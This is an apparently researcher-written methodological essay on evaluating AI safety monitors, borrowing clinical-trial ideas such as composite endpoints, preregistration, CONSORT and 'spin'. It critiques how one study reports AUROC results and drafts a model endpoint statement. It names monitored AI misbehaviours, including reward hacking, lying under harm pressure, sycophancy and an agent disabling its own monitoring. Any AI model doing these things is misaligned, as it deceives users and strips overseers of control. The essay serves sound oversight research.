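The researchers suggest that the observer scores lower after reasoning mainly because the answer format is coarser. But the monitor lost only 0.006 in the same format, while the observer lost 0.084. Their explanation could still be right if reasoning helped GLM-5.3 enough to offset the effect of the format and did not help the observer as much. The researchers could check this by letting both methods reason and then scoring the probabilities each method assigns to the answers instead of the percentages it states.

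For the variant in which the assistant reports on itself, the researchers tested six checkpoints and kept the one with the highest reasoning AUROC, but they compared it with the observer on non-reasoning AUROC. Another checkpoint might have done better on that metric, which could account for a little of the observer's 0.030 lead over this variant.

An appendix describes another evaluation, not included in the headline average, in which each method predicts features of the assistant's reply, such as its opening words, from the user's prompt alone. The activation oracle was right on 71% of 489 questions and the observer on 63%. Excluding this evaluation from an average for oversight is reasonable, because it doesn't test for misbehaviour and the oracle's training had included predicting replies. A dated list of evaluations would have shown that the researchers decided to exclude it before they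 knew the result.

The reasoning result appears in the main text and again among the limitations. But the abstract gives only the non-reasoning averages, so someone who reads only the abstract would not learn that the lead over the monitor disappears with reasoning.

### A dangerous task behind a good average

A single primary number can hide a failure on the task that matters most. An average gain of 0.03 over 30 tasks could consist of gains of 0.035 on 29 of them and a loss of 0.115 on the last task, which might be detecting an agent that disables its own monitoring. The observer's average of 0.907 includes scores of 0.985 on reward hacking and 0.814 on lies under harm pressure, where the observer did slightly worse than the best baseline. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, the overall effect of map-reduce also averaged a large drop in truthfulness with an improvement in refusals.

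Medical researchers have the same difficulty with composite endpoints, which count whichever of several events happens first. In RENAAL, a trial of losartan in people with diabetes and kidney disease, 52% of these first events were a doubling in the level of a blood marker of kidney damage, 19% were kidney failure, and 29% were deaths. The FDA warns that a composite can improve while its most important component gets worse, and advises researchers to examine and report every component.

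The objection is a good reason to report other endpoints too, but not to drop the primary one. *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome* calls the choice of a single outcome a "pragmatic simplification", which helps researchers decide how large a study must be and keeps them from reading too much into the results of many tests. CONSORT still asks them to report all harms in each group, whether or not the harms are statistically significant. A drop in AUROC on a dangerous task should likewise be reported as a warning even if it isn't significant after correction for multiple tests, because those corrections protect against false claims of benefit.

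Warnings can also be false alarms. With the spread and noise assumed for the imaginary study, the worst of 30 measured gains would typically be about −0.10, even though the average is 0.03. Some task will nearly always look bad, and it is easy to think of a reason why that task is important after seeing the results.

The researchers should therefore name the dangerous task in advance and test it with more items. Ruling out a drop of more than 0.05 on that task, with 80% power if the true change is zero, takes about 1,000 items instead of 200. Ruling out a drop of more than 0.02 takes about 6,300. They can then recommend the larger training set only if there is an average gain and the results rule out a drop larger than the chosen limit.

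### A model endpoint statement

For the imaginary study, the researchers could register the following:

> The primary endpoint is the change in AUROC between predictors trained on 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, averaged over all 30 held-out tasks with equal weight. We will average three training runs per size, use the last checkpoint and every item, and run a two-sided paired t-test across tasks at the 5% level. This gives us 80% power to detect a true average gain of 0.034. If the primary endpoint shows a significant gain, we will test three secondary endpoints, using Holm's correction to keep their combined error rate at 5%: the same average gain with a second monitored model; the number of tasks that improve; and the average change in the share of unsafe items caught, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms on separate data. Whatever the average shows, we will report in the abstract the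 result for the dangerous task, task 17, which has 1,000 items and involves an agent disabling its own monitoring. We will recommend the larger training set only if the primary endpoint shows a significant gain and the 95% interval for task 17 excludes a drop of more than 0.05. All other analyses, including results for each kind of behaviour, are exploratory. We have not yet run any predictor on these 30 tasks. The paper will list every change to this plan, with its date, the reason, and the results we had seen by then.

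### Two summaries of the same results

Suppose the four endpoints come out as in the earlier table. On task 17, AUROC falls by 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.075. The researchers also notice that the gain on the six sycophancy tasks was 0.09, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.02. This summary keeps the ranking:

> More training data raised our primary endpoint, average AUROC on 30 held-out tasks, by 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05). We also saw the gain with a second monitored model. We did not show that more data helps on most tasks, or that it helps catch more unsafe items at a fixed false-alarm rate. On the task we had named as dangerous, AUROC fell by 0.04 (0.005 to 0.075), so we do not recommend the larger training set. An exploratory analysis suggests larger gains on sycophancy.

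This one blurs it:

> More training data significantly improves how well safety predictors detect unsafe behaviour. AUROC rose on 21 of 30 held-out tasks (p = 0.043). It rose by 0.09 on sycophancy (p = 0.02) and by 0.037 with a second monitored model (p = 0.004).

The numbers in the blurred summary are all correct, but the summary replaces the primary result with larger or more striking ones and presents the sycophancy gain as if the researchers had planned to test it. It counts the improved tasks as a success, although that endpoint was not significant after Holm's correction. It also leaves out the share of unsafe items caught and the drop on task 17, the results a developer would most need before using the predictor.

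Medical researchers call this kind of writing spin. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* counts an abstract as spin if it focuses on one significant primary outcome and passes over others that were not significant. To prevent this, *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* recommends stating the primary outcome explicitly and including only the key secondary objectives. If the ranked summary is too long for a conference, the sentence about sycophancy should be cut first. The result for task 17 has to stay, because the researchers had already promised to report it when they did not yet know what it would be.
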